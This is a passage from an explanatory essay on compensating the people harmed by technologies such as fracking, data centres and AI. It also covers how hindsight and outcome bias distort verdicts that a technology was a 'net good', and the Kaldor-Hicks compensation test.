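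Water pollution is easier to prove because a family can test its water, but the outcome of a claim is still uncertain. In 2016 a federal jury awarded $4.24 million to two families in Dimock, Pennsylvania, who blamed Cabot Oil & Gas for methane in their water. The judge threw out the verdict the next year, citing weak evidence among other problems, and the families settled privately.

Many families settle before trial and agree to keep quiet. In 2011 the Hallowich family of western Pennsylvania accepted $750,000 from three gas companies in a confidential settlement, and the amount became public only because two newspapers went to court. Confidentiality may be good for the family that signs, but neighbours don't learn what the company thought the claim was worth, and researchers lose evidence that might help establish the cause.

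### Wells that outlast their owners

Old wells can leak for decades, so regulators make companies deposit a bond before drilling. If the company fails to plug the well, the government uses the bond to pay for the work. This should avoid disputes over who caused the damage, but the bonds have been too small. From 1960 until 2024, the minimum bond for a lease on federal land was $10,000, however many wells the company drilled there. Daniel Raimi and colleagues estimated in 2021 that plugging a typical old well and restoring the land around it costs about $76,000.

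If the company goes bankrupt, taxpayers cover the difference. In 2021, Congress set aside $4.7 billion for plugging abandoned wells. Most of those wells are older than the shale boom, and most fracked wells are still producing, so their clean-up costs will come later. Those costs may also be higher, since Raimi and colleagues found that each extra 1,000 feet of depth raised the cost by about a fifth.

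### Trade Adjustment Assistance

The main American attempt to compensate the losers from an economic change dates from 1962, when Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance for workers who had lost their jobs to imports. Workers laid off from the same firm sent a petition to the Labor Department, where an investigator decided whether imports, or the firm's decision to move production abroad, had contributed importantly to the layoffs. If so, the workers could retrain at public expense and draw income support for up to two and a half years. Those aged 50 or over could choose wage insurance, which paid half the difference between their old wage and a lower new one, up to $10,000 over two years.

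Trade Adjustment Assistance reached few of the people it was meant for. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared local labour markets that were more and less exposed to Chinese imports. For every extra $1,000 of imports per worker, government payments rose by about $58 a year per resident. Trade Adjustment Assistance accounted for about 23 cents of that, and disability insurance for more than 30 times as much. The extra payments replaced only about a tenth of the household income that people in those places lost.

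Workers who did get in may have gained a good deal. Benjamin Hyman compared workers whose petitions happened to go to lenient investigators with workers whose petitions went to strict ones. The first group was more likely to be approved, for reasons unrelated to its prospects. Approval raised a worker's earnings by about $50,000 in total over ten years, though the yearly gain had disappeared by the end. An earlier evaluation for the Labor Department found that, four years later, participants earned less than the unemployed workers they were matched with. Those workers may have had better prospects to start with, so Hyman's comparison is probably more reliable.

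Congress let the US Trade Adjustment Assistance programme's authority to accept new groups of workers lapse on 1 July 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Displaced translators and programmers would rarely have qualified anyway, because the law covered jobs lost to foreign trade, not software.

### Why the payments missed

These schemes failed for four different reasons, each of which suggests its own remedy:

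- **The losers are hard to identify.** Nobody can pick out the babies whom drilling harmed. A government could pay everyone exposed, at the price of giving money to many people who came to no harm.
- **The cause is hard to prove.** Pennsylvania has a partial answer for well water. If it goes bad within 2,500 feet of a shale well and within a year of drilling, the law presumes that the driller is responsible, and the company has to show otherwise. That gives companies a reason to test the water before they start.
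- **The payment goes to the wrong place or comes too late.** Royalties go to absent owners and fees to county budgets. Workers applying for trade assistance had to wait for an investigator's decision after losing their jobs. Payments that start automatically, to an address or a person, would avoid both problems.
- **The winners have no reason to pay.** A gas customer in Minneapolis doesn't know which families lost, and would be no better off for paying them. Only a tax or a levy could collect from people like that.

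The final reason matters most politically, because the other three problems can be solved only if somebody has raised the money. It also explains why drillers paid royalties without any such law. They needed the mineral owner's signature to get the gas but needed nothing from the neighbour.

### Living beside a data centre

For data centres, regulators have mostly tried to stop costs from reaching other people, which is easier than compensating them afterwards. In 2025, Ohio regulators approved a special tariff for the utility AEP Ohio. For up to 12 years, a large new data centre must pay for at least 85 percent of the electricity capacity it requests, even if it uses less. If the company abandons the site, households do not have to pay the whole cost of the lines built for it. But the tariff covers only one utility's wires and does not address the shortage of generating capacity that has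 raised bills across 13 states.

Companies also sign agreements with towns, typically promising money for local services or limits on noise. Some make wider promises, as Microsoft did in January 2026 when it pledged to pay electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centres and to stop asking local governments for lower property taxes. These commitments have the same weakness as Pennsylvania's fee, since a town government can accept a new fire station while the nearest homeowners get nothing.

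Compensating those homeowners would be cheap. Suppose 500 houses worth $400,000 each stand within 1.5 miles of a large site. If prices fall by 1.3 to 1.8 percent, as Liu found, the owners lose $2.6 million to $3.6 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of even a $500 million campus. At the 6.8 percent that another study found near the largest sites, they would lose $13.6 million, or under 3 percent of that cost. A company could guarantee the prices before building, while the town can still withhold a permit. The permit gives the town the kind of bargaining power that mineral owners had and their neighbours lacked.

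### Displaced workers and a tax on the winners

No American programme compensates people specifically for losing work to AI. The most common proposal is to revive wage insurance and extend it to these workers. Hyman, with Brian Kovak and Adam Leive, compared displaced workers just old enough to qualify for the earlier scheme with those slightly too young. Eligible workers went back to work sooner and earned more over the following years, presumably because they could afford to take a worse-paid job instead of waiting for a better one.

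Wage insurance would still cover only a small part of the long-run loss. On Goldman Sachs's estimate, a worker displaced from a $60,000 job would lose $60,000 over a decade if the whole earnings gap opened at once, or $33,000 if it built up evenly. Two years of insurance would pay back $6,000 in the first case and $900 in the second. The worker would have got nothing under the old rules, which excluded people whose new job paid more than $50,000.

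Paying for more generous help would require collecting some of the winners' gains. One percent of the $172 billion a year that American users say they gain from AI is $1.72 billion, enough to cover a $33,000 loss for about 52,000 workers each year. But most users pay nothing for AI, and their gain isn't money they receive. Raising the $1.72 billion equally from all users would take about $15 a year each. By Collis's figures, 44 percent would give up AI for $1 a month, and many of them would stop using it rather than pay. Their small gain would then be lost, along with the revenue from them.

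Other proposals would therefore collect from the companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in 2025 that the government take about 3 percent of what customers pay to use AI models. A 2020 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, the "windfall clause", would have companies promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high level, such as 1 percent of the world's output. Companies give up little by promising this while they all think such profits unlikely, which partly solves the problem of winners with no reason to pay. But the money would come only if one company became richer than any in history, and workers could lose their jobs long before that.

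### Authors, lawsuits and incidents

The largest payment so far has gone to authors and publishers. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over roughly 500,000 books. The judge had already ruled that training an AI model on books could be legal, so the settlement was for downloading pirated copies. An author received money if a book was on the list of pirated works and had a registered copyright, whether or not AI had reduced its sales. The settlement paid illustrators nothing for commissions they had lost to image generators.

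Some people harmed by AI may have a better claim in future. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet*. None of the main bills on advanced AI is law. Such liability might help someone whose bank account an AI agent emptied by mistake, but it would do little for a translator who loses work, because a system that translates well and cheaply is doing what its developers intended.

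People also can't claim compensation for a harm if they don't know that AI was involved. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula et al., 2026) is a study of how American states govern their own AI systems, based on 49 documents from 19 states and interviews with nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council. North Carolina's framework directs state agencies to notify people whom an AI system may affect, but it also states that it creates no enforceable right. Someone who loses a benefit because of a faulty system may never learn that AI was involved, and has no AI-specific right to challenge the decision.

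Compensation is rare even for harms that reach the news. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examined what followed 1,060 incidents in a public list of AI harms. The researchers sorted 200 cases by hand to develop categories of response, then used a language model to classify all 1,060.

| What followed | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The company or person responsible made a public statement | 541 | 51% |
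| Somebody investigated | 357 | 34% |
| Somebody sued | 176 | 17% |
| Authorities or employers imposed a penalty | 114 | 11% |
| Victims received compensation | 65 | 6% |

Penalties were more common than compensation, but fines go to the government, not to victims. The US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion over the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy obtained millions of users' data. Payments to victims were mostly much smaller. DoorDash paid $2.5 million over its misleading handling of couriers' tips, and a Milan court ordered Google to pay one businessman €3,800 for damaging search suggestions.

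The 6 percent figure is rough. The list relies on public reports, so it misses private settlements, and some of the lawsuits had not finished. The language model agreed with human coders 87 percent of the time across all the categories, but compensation was rare, so even a small error rate could greatly change the figure. If the model wrongly reported compensation in 3 percent of the cases that had none, about 30 of the 65 reported cases would be mistakes. Some incidents may not have caused a loss that called for compensation. But the list leaves out nearly everyone who lost work to AI or was never hired because of it, so the share of all AI's losers who received anything is probably far below 6 percent.

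### How paying illustrators could cost them their customers

Compensation can also change what the winners do. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a website, like Adobe Stock or Shutterstock, that sells pictures by human artists alongside images from an AI system trained on those pictures. If the artists leave, as they can, the website loses their pictures as training data and its AI gets worse.

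Suppose a website sells pictures to 1,000 customers, who are lined up by taste with a weaker illustrator at one end and a stronger one at the other. The weaker illustrator's picture is worth $4 to the nearest customer, and the stronger one's is worth $8. Each picture is worth $1 less for every 100 places a customer is from its illustrator. An AI image is worth $6 to every customer, whatever their taste, so the website charges $6 for it. The website sets a single price for human pictures and gives the illustrators half of the takings. The weaker illustrator needs to earn $150 to stay.

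Without payment for training data, the website can't charge more than $3 for a human picture. At $3 the weaker illustrator sells 100 pictures and earns exactly $150, and at any higher price she would leave. If the law requires the website to share half of its AI revenue equally between the illustrators, she will stay without selling anything. The website can then raise the price of human pictures to $7 and push most customers towards AI. Putting these numbers into the model gives:

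| | No payment for training data | Payment required |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a human picture | $3 | $7 |
| Pictures sold, weaker illustrator | 100 | 0 |
| Pictures sold, stronger illustrator | 500 | 100 |
| AI images sold | 400 | 900 |
| Weaker illustrator's income | $150 | $1,350 |
| Stronger illustrator's income | $750 | $1,700 |
| Website's income | $3,300 | $3,050 |
| Consumer surplus | $1,300 | $50 |
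| Total | $5,500 | $6,150 |

Both illustrators are much better paid and sell far less of their work. The total rises because more customers get an image that suits them exactly. But customers lose nearly all their surplus, since the website now charges most of them the full value of what they buy. In this case the cost of compensation falls mostly on ordinary buyers, the diffuse winners from AI, and only slightly on the company that runs it.

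The result depends on a website that sells both human-made and AI images and sets both prices. It doesn't apply to a freelancer whose client switches to another company's chatbot, because that company has no sales of human work to protect or sacrifice. Luo and colleagues also find that demand for human pictures can recover if getting a good image out of the AI takes enough effort. If the website pays artists according to how much their work improves the AI, those who contribute little may earn too little to stay. The model is a warning about one way of compensating artists, and nobody has yet tested it against sales data.

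### The case against targeted compensation

Many economists would prefer not to single out the losers from a particular technology, partly because of the cost of identifying them. Trade Adjustment Assistance required an investigation of every petition, and deciding whether AI caused a layoff would be harder still, since a firm can blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. Employers might even prefer to blame AI if that got their former staff compensation.

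Paying people can also weaken their reasons to avoid harm. If families received $16,600 for every birth within 1 km of a well, some might stay near wells instead of moving away, and others might move in. Long-term payments to translators could likewise keep people in a trade with shrinking demand. Wage insurance has less of this problem because it pays only people who have found another job. A one-off payment to people who already lived near a site would not attract newcomers.

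Compensating only people who lose work to AI could also be unfair to others who lose their jobs, since a bookkeeper replaced by software and one whose employer went bankrupt both still have rent to pay. Unemployment insurance, health insurance and retraining open to everyone would help both, without requiring proof of what caused the loss. In the places hit by Chinese imports, general programmes like these paid out almost all of the extra money people received.

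But that record also weakens the argument, because those programmes replaced only about a tenth of the lost income. Disability insurance, one of the larger sources, pays people only if they cannot work, so it is a poor way to help them into new jobs. General insurance also gives a company no reason to cause less harm. A government could charge companies for the damage they do and separately help people according to their losses, whatever the cause. The charge would have to depend on the damage. Pennsylvania's fee depends on a well's age and the price of gas, so a driller cannot lower it by moving a well further from a house.

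Some losses aren't covered by any general programme. Unemployment insurance doesn't cover a graduate who has never had a job, and ordinary home insurance doesn't pay when a house loses value because a data centre is built next door.

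## How does hindsight distort a verdict of "net good"?

People who judge a technology afterwards can count what happened, which the people who approved it could not. But knowing the result also distorts their judgment. They tend to think the outcome was bound to happen, and they can choose which effects to count, over which years and against what alternative, after seeing which choice gives the answer they prefer.

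### Knowing how it turned out

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was. Research on it began with the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), he gave Israeli students a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as Britain's war against the Gurkas of Nepal in 1814. One group saw four possible outcomes and estimated the probability of each. Four other groups read the same account plus a sentence stating that one of the outcomes had happened. This sentence was false for three of the four groups.

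Students who did not know the outcome gave the British a 34 percent chance of winning, on average, while those who had read that the British won gave them 57 percent. The average estimate for a Gurka victory rose from 21 to 38 percent among students who had read that the Gurkas won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, and in every one, students rated an outcome as more likely if they had read that it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The reported outcome also affected which facts students thought had mattered. On a seven-point scale, students who read of a British victory rated the importance of British officers having learned caution after early defeats at 5.8, while those who read of a Gurka victory rated it at 4.1.

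Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, but the gap hardly shrank, to 9.2 points. People also misremember their own forecasts. In early 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict what would happen on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. Weeks or months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they thought had taken place.

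Someone who has read the studies of babies born near wells is likely to overestimate how obvious the danger was in 2010, when New York suspended fracking and Pennsylvania allowed it. The largest study of those births came out seven years later. New York's officials acted on a suspicion, and whether they were right depends on how strong that suspicion was at the time.

Replications of Fischhoff's 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one success, with 890 people, and two failures. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), found no clear difference among 431 Brazilians. But psychologists have found hindsight bias in many other settings, including medical diagnoses and labour disputes, so the doubt is more about the size of the effect in Fischhoff's task than about whether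 the bias exists.

### A bad bet that usually pays

Outcome bias is the related mistake of judging a decision by its result instead of by what the person deciding knew. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). In one case, an operation would relieve a 55-year-old man's chest pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 percent of patients died from it. The doctor's decision to operate received an average rating of 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

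*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated this case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version, and found a larger effect. Even people who said the outcome should not count rated the decision higher when the patient lived.

With a rare disaster, this bias nearly always favours the person who took the risk. Suppose a technology has a 95 percent chance of bringing a gain of $100 million and a 5 percent chance of causing a loss of $5,000 million. Its expected value, in millions of dollars, is

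0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 5,000 = 95 − 250 = −155

This is a bad bet, but 95 times in 100 people looking back will see a gain of $100 million and no disaster. A country that took 20 such bets would have a 36 percent chance (0.95 to the 20th power) of avoiding disaster every time. It would then have gained $2 billion from a policy with an expected loss of $3.1 billion.

The worst harms people fear from AI, such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of human control, may never happen. An economist in 2050 might then add up cheaper software, better medicines and some lost jobs, and call AI a clear success. Even if that sum were correct, the decision to build AI so quickly could still have been reckless, given the risks. Hindsight is most biased about a disaster that would kill everyone, because people could only look back on AI if that disaster had not happened.

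The obvious reply is that outcomes are also evidence about the risk. If nothing goes wrong for decades, perhaps the danger was small all along. Baron and Hershey accept the general point: someone who knows nothing about a deck of cards learns something about it from each card drawn. How much people learn depends on how often they draw. Suppose we think it equally likely that AI has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster each year and that it has a 0.1 percent chance. After n years without a disaster, the probability that the higher figure is right is

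0.95ⁿ ÷ (0.95ⁿ + 0.999ⁿ)

This falls from 50 percent to 49 percent after one quiet year, 38 percent after ten and 18 percent after thirty. A safe record is therefore evidence, but it builds up slowly and applies only to similar risks. AI companies release stronger systems every few months, so ten quiet years with weaker systems would be weak evidence about the safety of newer ones. Near misses are more common than disasters, so investigators can learn from them sooner.

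### Four hundred to one

The benefits of fracking had a price years before most of the harms did. In 2012 a group of Yale graduates that included the economist Paul MacAvoy estimated that shale gas was worth 400 times what it cost the community. Blogs and columns spread the figure, among them Marginal Revolution's *$100 Billion in Consumer Surplus from Fracking*, which called the calculation crude. The published version is Ames, Corridore and colleagues (2013), in *The Arithmetic of Shale Gas*. It has two steps:

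- **Benefits.** The price of gas fell by $4.02 per thousand cubic feet between 2008 and 2011. Multiplied by the 25.6 trillion cubic feet produced in 2008, that saved buyers $102.9 billion a year.
- **Costs.** If companies drilled 10,000 wells a year and caused 100 spills, each costing $2.5 million to clean up, the damage would come to $250 million a year.

The benefit figure attributes the whole fall in price to fracking, although gas was expensive in 2008 and a recession followed. It also omits producers' losses, which offset much of what buyers gained. Hausman and Kellogg later estimated the net gain at $48 billion a year. The cost figure covers only spills and contaminated water. Ames and colleagues mention noise, smells and air pollution but put no price on them, and they leave out climate damage. Adding Hausman and Kellogg's estimates of the climate cost, $3 billion to $28 billion a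 year, would by itself reduce the ratio of benefits to costs from 400 to between 32 and 3.6.

A verdict on fracking in 2012 could include little research on health. The large Pennsylvania study of births came out in December 2017 and covered babies born up to 2013. The study of deaths among older people came out in 2022 and covered the years to 2015. Gas prices are available the day they change, but a researcher studying birth weight has to wait for the births, obtain the records and match each mother's address to the nearest wells.

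People can easily mistake an unmeasured harm for no harm. The Daily Beast's *Where Are All the Fracking Accidents?* repeated the $100 billion estimate under a headline that would make readers think of explosions and spills. They would not think of a slightly low birth weight as an accident, and in most cases no doctor could trace it to a well.

Evidence for some benefits also came late. The estimate that cheap heating prevents thousands of winter deaths a year first appeared in 2019, using data that ended in 2010. Effects with a market price, good or bad, tend to be measured before effects on health. If the same happens with AI, estimates of what chatbots are worth to their users will appear years before anyone knows how chatbots affected children who grew up with them.

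### Eleven thousand lives

At a congressional hearing in September 2021, Gary Palmer, a Republican from Alabama, used the heating study to argue that Democratic climate plans would make gas more expensive and cause deaths. He said cheap gas was "saving 11,000 lives per year", a claim the fact-checking site PolitiFact rated Half True.

Greenberg (2021) explains in *Do low natural gas prices save 11,000 lives a year?* that Palmer reported the study's estimate fairly, though the study's published version raised it to 12,500. But the estimate covered only one effect of cheap gas. Seema Jayachandran, one of the economists who made it, told PolitiFact that they had not included air pollution, which also affects how many people die. Palmer presented this one benefit as if it were the net effect.

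Counting the effects the claim left out is harder than it sounds. Greenberg set the claim beside an estimate that higher temperatures cause 12,000 early deaths a year in the United States, but that figure covers warming from every source in the world, and American shale gas is responsible for only a small part of it, if any. The missing effect of air pollution could also favour gas, since power stations polluted less after switching from coal. PolitiFact was right that the claim was incomplete, but the numbers in its article do not show whether a complete account would make gas look better or worse.

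Either side can easily leave out harms or benefits. Ames and colleagues wrote in response to a *New York Times* editorial that called for safer drilling and, they complained, ignored the gains to consumers, but they ignored most of the harms themselves.

### Two verdicts on Appalachian gas

Two American think tanks reached opposite conclusions about what gas had done for Appalachia. Frei and Furchtgott-Roth (2025), in *Hydraulic Fracturing and Economic Outcomes*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, estimated that New York's fracking ban had cost residents of its southern counties $11,000 each, or $27,000 per household. O'Leary (2025), in *Frackalachia Update 2025*, a report for the Ohio River Valley Institute, which campaigns for clean energy, concluded that gas had failed to bring prosperity to the counties that produce it.

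The studies measured different things. Frei and Furchtgott-Roth used difference-in-differences to compare seven New York counties with seven across the border in Pennsylvania from 2002 to 2022. They measured gross domestic product (GDP) per head, the value of what a county produces divided by its population. When a company pumps $1 million worth of gas in a Pennsylvania county, most of that value counts towards the county's GDP, even if the money goes to shareholders in Texas and lenders in New York City.

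O'Leary looked at income instead. In the same 14 counties, he found that income per head had stayed about the same on both sides of the border, with no sign of an extra $11,000 in Pennsylvania. He also divided the 30 counties that produce nearly all Appalachian gas into two groups:

| | Mining, including gas, under a fifth of GDP | Mining, including gas, over a fifth of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in GDP, 2008 to 2023 | 94% | 140% |
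| GDP per head | $71,289 | $87,894 |
| Income per head | $62,792 | $52,079 |
| Income as a share of GDP | 88% | 60% |

The counties that depended most on gas produced more per person but earned less. This does not show that gas made them poorer, because the less dependent counties include well-off suburbs of Pittsburgh, but it does show why GDP is a poor guide to how residents are doing. In the Heritage report's figures, output per person excluding mining was higher in the New York counties throughout. Pennsylvania's lead therefore came entirely from mining, the industry whose earnings are most likely to leave the county.

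O'Leary's income figures may understate what Pennsylvanians gained. Frei and Furchtgott-Roth also looked at income reported on tax returns, and by that measure the Pennsylvania counties overtook New York's after 2010 and stayed ahead. The figures O'Leary used include government payments such as Medicare, most of which do not appear on tax returns. If New Yorkers received more of those payments, that could hide a difference in wages and royalties.

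The two reports also differ in what they compare gas counties with. O'Leary found that jobs in the 30 counties fell by 1 percent between 2008 and 2023, while jobs nationally rose by 14 percent. But these counties had been losing jobs and people since the steel industry collapsed in the 1970s and 1980s. If they would have lost 4 percent of their jobs without gas, then gas raised employment by about 3 percent. O'Leary told the television station WFMJ (*ORVI report says fracking industry fails to deliver on economic promises*) that the institute was not claiming that fracking had caused the trends, although in the report it blames the industry for contributing to the loss of workers.

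The Heritage comparison is better designed to test whether New York's residents lost by the ban, but it uses a worse measure. Bartik and colleagues compared similar counties and measured income. They found a gain of about $3,900 a year per household before subtracting the loss in quality of life, which is only about a seventh of $27,000. Neither think tank counted the harm to health. Frei and Furchtgott-Roth dismissed it in an appendix, arguing that causation had not been proved, although the Pennsylvania study of births used the same method as their own report.

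The Ohio River Valley Institute has since applied its argument to AI. *The Appalachianization of America's Economy* warns that data centres, like gas wells, add a lot to local GDP but pay few local workers. A county that judges a data centre by the money invested in it would make the same mistake as one that judges a gas field by its output.

### Where the accounting stops

The institute's own reports show how much the end date can matter. The first edition, which Louisville Public Media (2021) covered, found that jobs in 22 gas counties grew by 1.7 percent from 2008 to 2019. With a few more years of data, Ohio River Valley Institute's *Frackalachia Update* (2023) found 10,339 fewer jobs than in 2008.

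Those years included the pandemic, and the gas industry's trade group, the Marcellus Shale Coalition, complained in *2023 UPDATE* (2023) that the institute had left out the pandemic's effects. The complaint is reasonable for year-to-year comparisons, but the pandemic hit the rest of the country too, and gas employment fell for other reasons. By O'Leary's count, the industry cut 17,422 jobs in the three states between 2019 and 2023, about three in ten, while output kept rising. The 2025 edition added eight counties, so its loss of 7,605 jobs can't be compared directly with either earlier figure.

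For people born in fracking counties, an estimate that stopped in 2015 would show an earnings gain of nearly 10 percent, while one that covers 2000 to 2022 shows about 5 percent. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, fracking lowers emissions from electricity until about 2023 and raises them afterwards.

The start date can also mislead. The heating study and *The Arithmetic of Shale Gas* both measure the fall in price from a year when gas was unusually expensive. Researchers can guard against this by reporting the result for every possible end date, as Han and colleagues did with earnings, and by starting the comparison well before the technology arrived.

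### Compared with what?

Two of the economists who found more underweight babies near Pennsylvania's wells described lawmakers' options differently. In *Fracking Impacts Infant Health, New Study Reveals* (Gilpin), a local newspaper report, Katherine Meckel described a choice between allowing fracking for the sake of the economy and banning it. Janet Currie suggested that, since the harm did not extend much beyond two miles, the state could instead require "more of a buffer around wells".

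On Hausman and Kellogg's figures, fracking looks good compared with a ban, but it may look bad compared with fracking behind a wider buffer. Companies often drill sideways for 10,000 feet (about 3 km), so in many places they could reach the gas under a house from a site more than 1 km away. Nobody seems to have worked out what a 1 km buffer would cost nationally. If it used up 1 percent of the yearly gain of $48 billion, it would cost roughly $1 million for each underweight birth it prevented. It would also spare the neighbours the noise and reduce the risk to older people, so it could well be worth that price.

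Judging fracking a "net good" compared with no fracking doesn't show whether the state should have required the buffer. That test is too easy, because almost any useful invention passes it. Critics can make the opposite mistake by comparing what happened with ideal rules that no legislature would have passed. The fairest comparison is with an alternative that people were proposing at the time and could have carried out. For AI, that might be the same chatbots released after more safety testing.

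### People missing from the average

Some of the people a technology harms have died or moved away by the time anyone measures its effects. Later surveys miss an older person who died early because of pollution from a well. People who left because of the noise or the rent are included in another county's average.

Suppose a county has eight households earning $50,000 and two earning $20,000. The average is $44,000. If drilling pushes up rents and the two poorer households leave, the average rises to $50,000, though nobody earns more and two families have lost their homes.

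A technology can also look worse because people moved away. O'Leary found that 26 of the 30 Appalachian gas counties had lost population since 2008, nine of them by more than 10 percent. If the people who left were mostly young graduates with good prospects elsewhere, income per head would have fallen even if drilling had raised the pay of everyone who stayed.

Researchers can avoid missing the people who leave by choosing a group first and following its members wherever they go. Han and colleagues did this when they grouped workers by county of birth. Studies of AI often can't do the same. Payroll records leave out graduates nobody hired, and a survey of translators on a freelance site would miss the experienced ones who left after ChatGPT's release.

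### Errors that count against a technology

Most of these errors so far have favoured the technology, but some can count against it. A family whose tap water has gone bad makes a powerful news story. Cheap gas saved American households $13 billion a year on their bills, or about $40 a person, and hardly anyone would have noticed that fracking was the reason. Someone who judged fracking by what they had seen and read would probably remember the family and leave out the savings.

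Investigations add to the imbalance because, as Baron and Hershey point out, governments rarely set up commissions of inquiry into decisions that turned out well. After a disaster, hindsight bias makes the warnings look clearer than they were, and outcome bias makes the officials who missed them look incompetent. A regulator could therefore lose their job even if they were right to allow a technology with a tiny risk.

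A regulator who bans a useful technology has much less to fear. If New York's fracking ban did cost residents several thousand dollars a household, none of them can identify the royalty payments they would have received. The same would be true if strict rules delayed an AI tutor or a medicine, since the people it would have helped would not know who they are.

In hindsight, a technology looks better than it was if we overlook the risk of rare disasters that did not happen, slow damage to health, and people who have moved away. It looks worse than it was if we overlook small savings and the benefits that a ban prevented. For fracking in 2012, the errors that made it look better were larger, because the benefits had a market price and the harms did not.

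### What reviews of old forecasts found

American agencies must estimate the costs and benefits of major rules before adopting them, and economists have later checked how accurate those estimates were. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) examined 25 environmental and workplace safety rules and found that the forecast of total cost was too high for 12 and too low for six.

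The cost forecasts were often too high because the rules achieved less than expected. Some firms did not comply, and some pollution would have fallen anyway, so the benefits were smaller too. In other cases, firms found cheaper ways to comply that nobody had foreseen. Harrington and colleagues found that such inventions mattered most for rules that gave firms a financial reason to cut pollution instead of telling them how to do it.

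Later work looked at benefits too. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, made 34 comparisons of forecasts with results and found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. If an agency predicts costs of $100 million and benefits of $300 million, and both turn out a fifth lower, the rule still has a net benefit of $160 million instead of $200 million. An article in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation*, however, argues that agencies inflate the benefits, sometimes wildly, to sell their rules.

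Economists have studied few rules, and Morgenstern acknowledges that those may not be typical. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) drew on peer-reviewed studies of 13 major EPA rules. Every president since Jimmy Carter has told agencies to review existing regulations, but the agencies have seldom compared a rule's actual costs with its actual benefits.

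A new technology usually has no official forecast, only the promises of the people selling it. According to The Business Journal's *Appalachia's Natural Gas Counties Suffered as Production Boomed*, studies from around 2010 predicted that gas would bring 450,000 jobs to the region. By O'Leary's count, the industry employed about 55,000 people in the three states in 2019. Frei and Furchtgott-Roth cite an estimate that each oil and gas job creates another 2.17 jobs locally, which would bring the total to only about 175,000. The American Chemistry Council, a trade group, also predicted five huge plastics plants and more than 100,000 jobs, but companies built only one plant.

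### Which safeguards work

Warning people about hindsight bias does little to reduce it. Fischhoff's students did hardly better when he asked them to ignore the outcome. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) found that warnings do not remove the bias, though reconstructing how things looked at the time might. Safeguards that do not depend on memory or good intentions are more reliable.

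One way to limit hindsight bias is to write down forecasts, with probabilities, before the outcome is known, so that nobody can misremember what they predicted. Testing their accuracy takes many forecasts, because a single forecast of 5 percent can't be proved wrong. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 5 percent chance, about five should happen. If an AI company estimates the chance of various accidents each time it releases a model, outsiders could eventually check whether its estimates are too low without waiting for the worst accident on the list.

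Another way to limit hindsight is to fix the criteria in advance. Aiyer and colleagues published their analysis plan before they collected any data, and a state could do the same before it approves a gas field or a data centre. It would have to specify the measure (income or GDP), whom to follow, what to compare the results with and when to report them. Ohio or Pennsylvania could have decided in 2008 whether a boom that raised output but left jobs unchanged would count as a success.

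A fixed list can leave out harms that nobody has thought of. Few officials in 2008 would have listed birth weight. So reviewers should be free to add effects, as long as they still report the original ones and say which they added later.

Repeated reviews can include evidence that arrives late. A review of fracking in 2012 would have found a benefit-to-cost ratio of 400 to one, one in 2018 would have included evidence on births, and one in 2023 would have added deaths among older people. Each review has to follow the same places and people as the last, or readers can't tell whether the technology changed or the sample did. The reviews also need to come early enough to affect what companies do next, because widening the buffer between wells and homes doesn't help a family if the well near them has already been drilled.

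## Should concentrated losses count for more than their sum?

In the running example, 1,000 people lose $10,000 each and 100 million people gain $1 each, a net gain of $90 million. Two reviewers could avoid every error of hindsight, agree on that figure, and still disagree about whether the technology was worth having. Some economists think that only the total matters, while others give more weight to large losses or to losses borne by poor people. Some philosophers would ignore gains as small as $1 when somebody else stands to lose a great deal. Others hold that certain harms wrong people whatever the total, unless those people agreed to them or received compensation.

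### Add up the money and leave the rest to taxes

The economists who devised the potential compensation test wanted to judge a policy without comparing one person's happiness with another's, which many of their colleagues thought impossible. In *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, John Hicks (1939) likened such comparisons to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. An average of the readings has no meaning until somebody decides how much weight to give each one, and he saw no good reason for any particular choice, including equal weights.

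Nicholas Kaldor avoided this problem by asking only whether compensation was possible. His example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which made bread cheaper and landowners poorer. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* quotes his view that an economist needed only to show that the rest of the country would still gain after compensating the landowners in full. He considered whether the landowners should actually get the money "a political question".

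Hicks did not think compensation was always due either. One common argument against it was that people should have allowed for the risk, and he thought it was probably decisive for inventions. By that reasoning, neither a translator who loses clients to a chatbot nor the owner of an old gas well has much of a claim, because new technology is a risk of any trade. The argument is weaker for a family whose tap water goes bad for reasons nobody warned them about.

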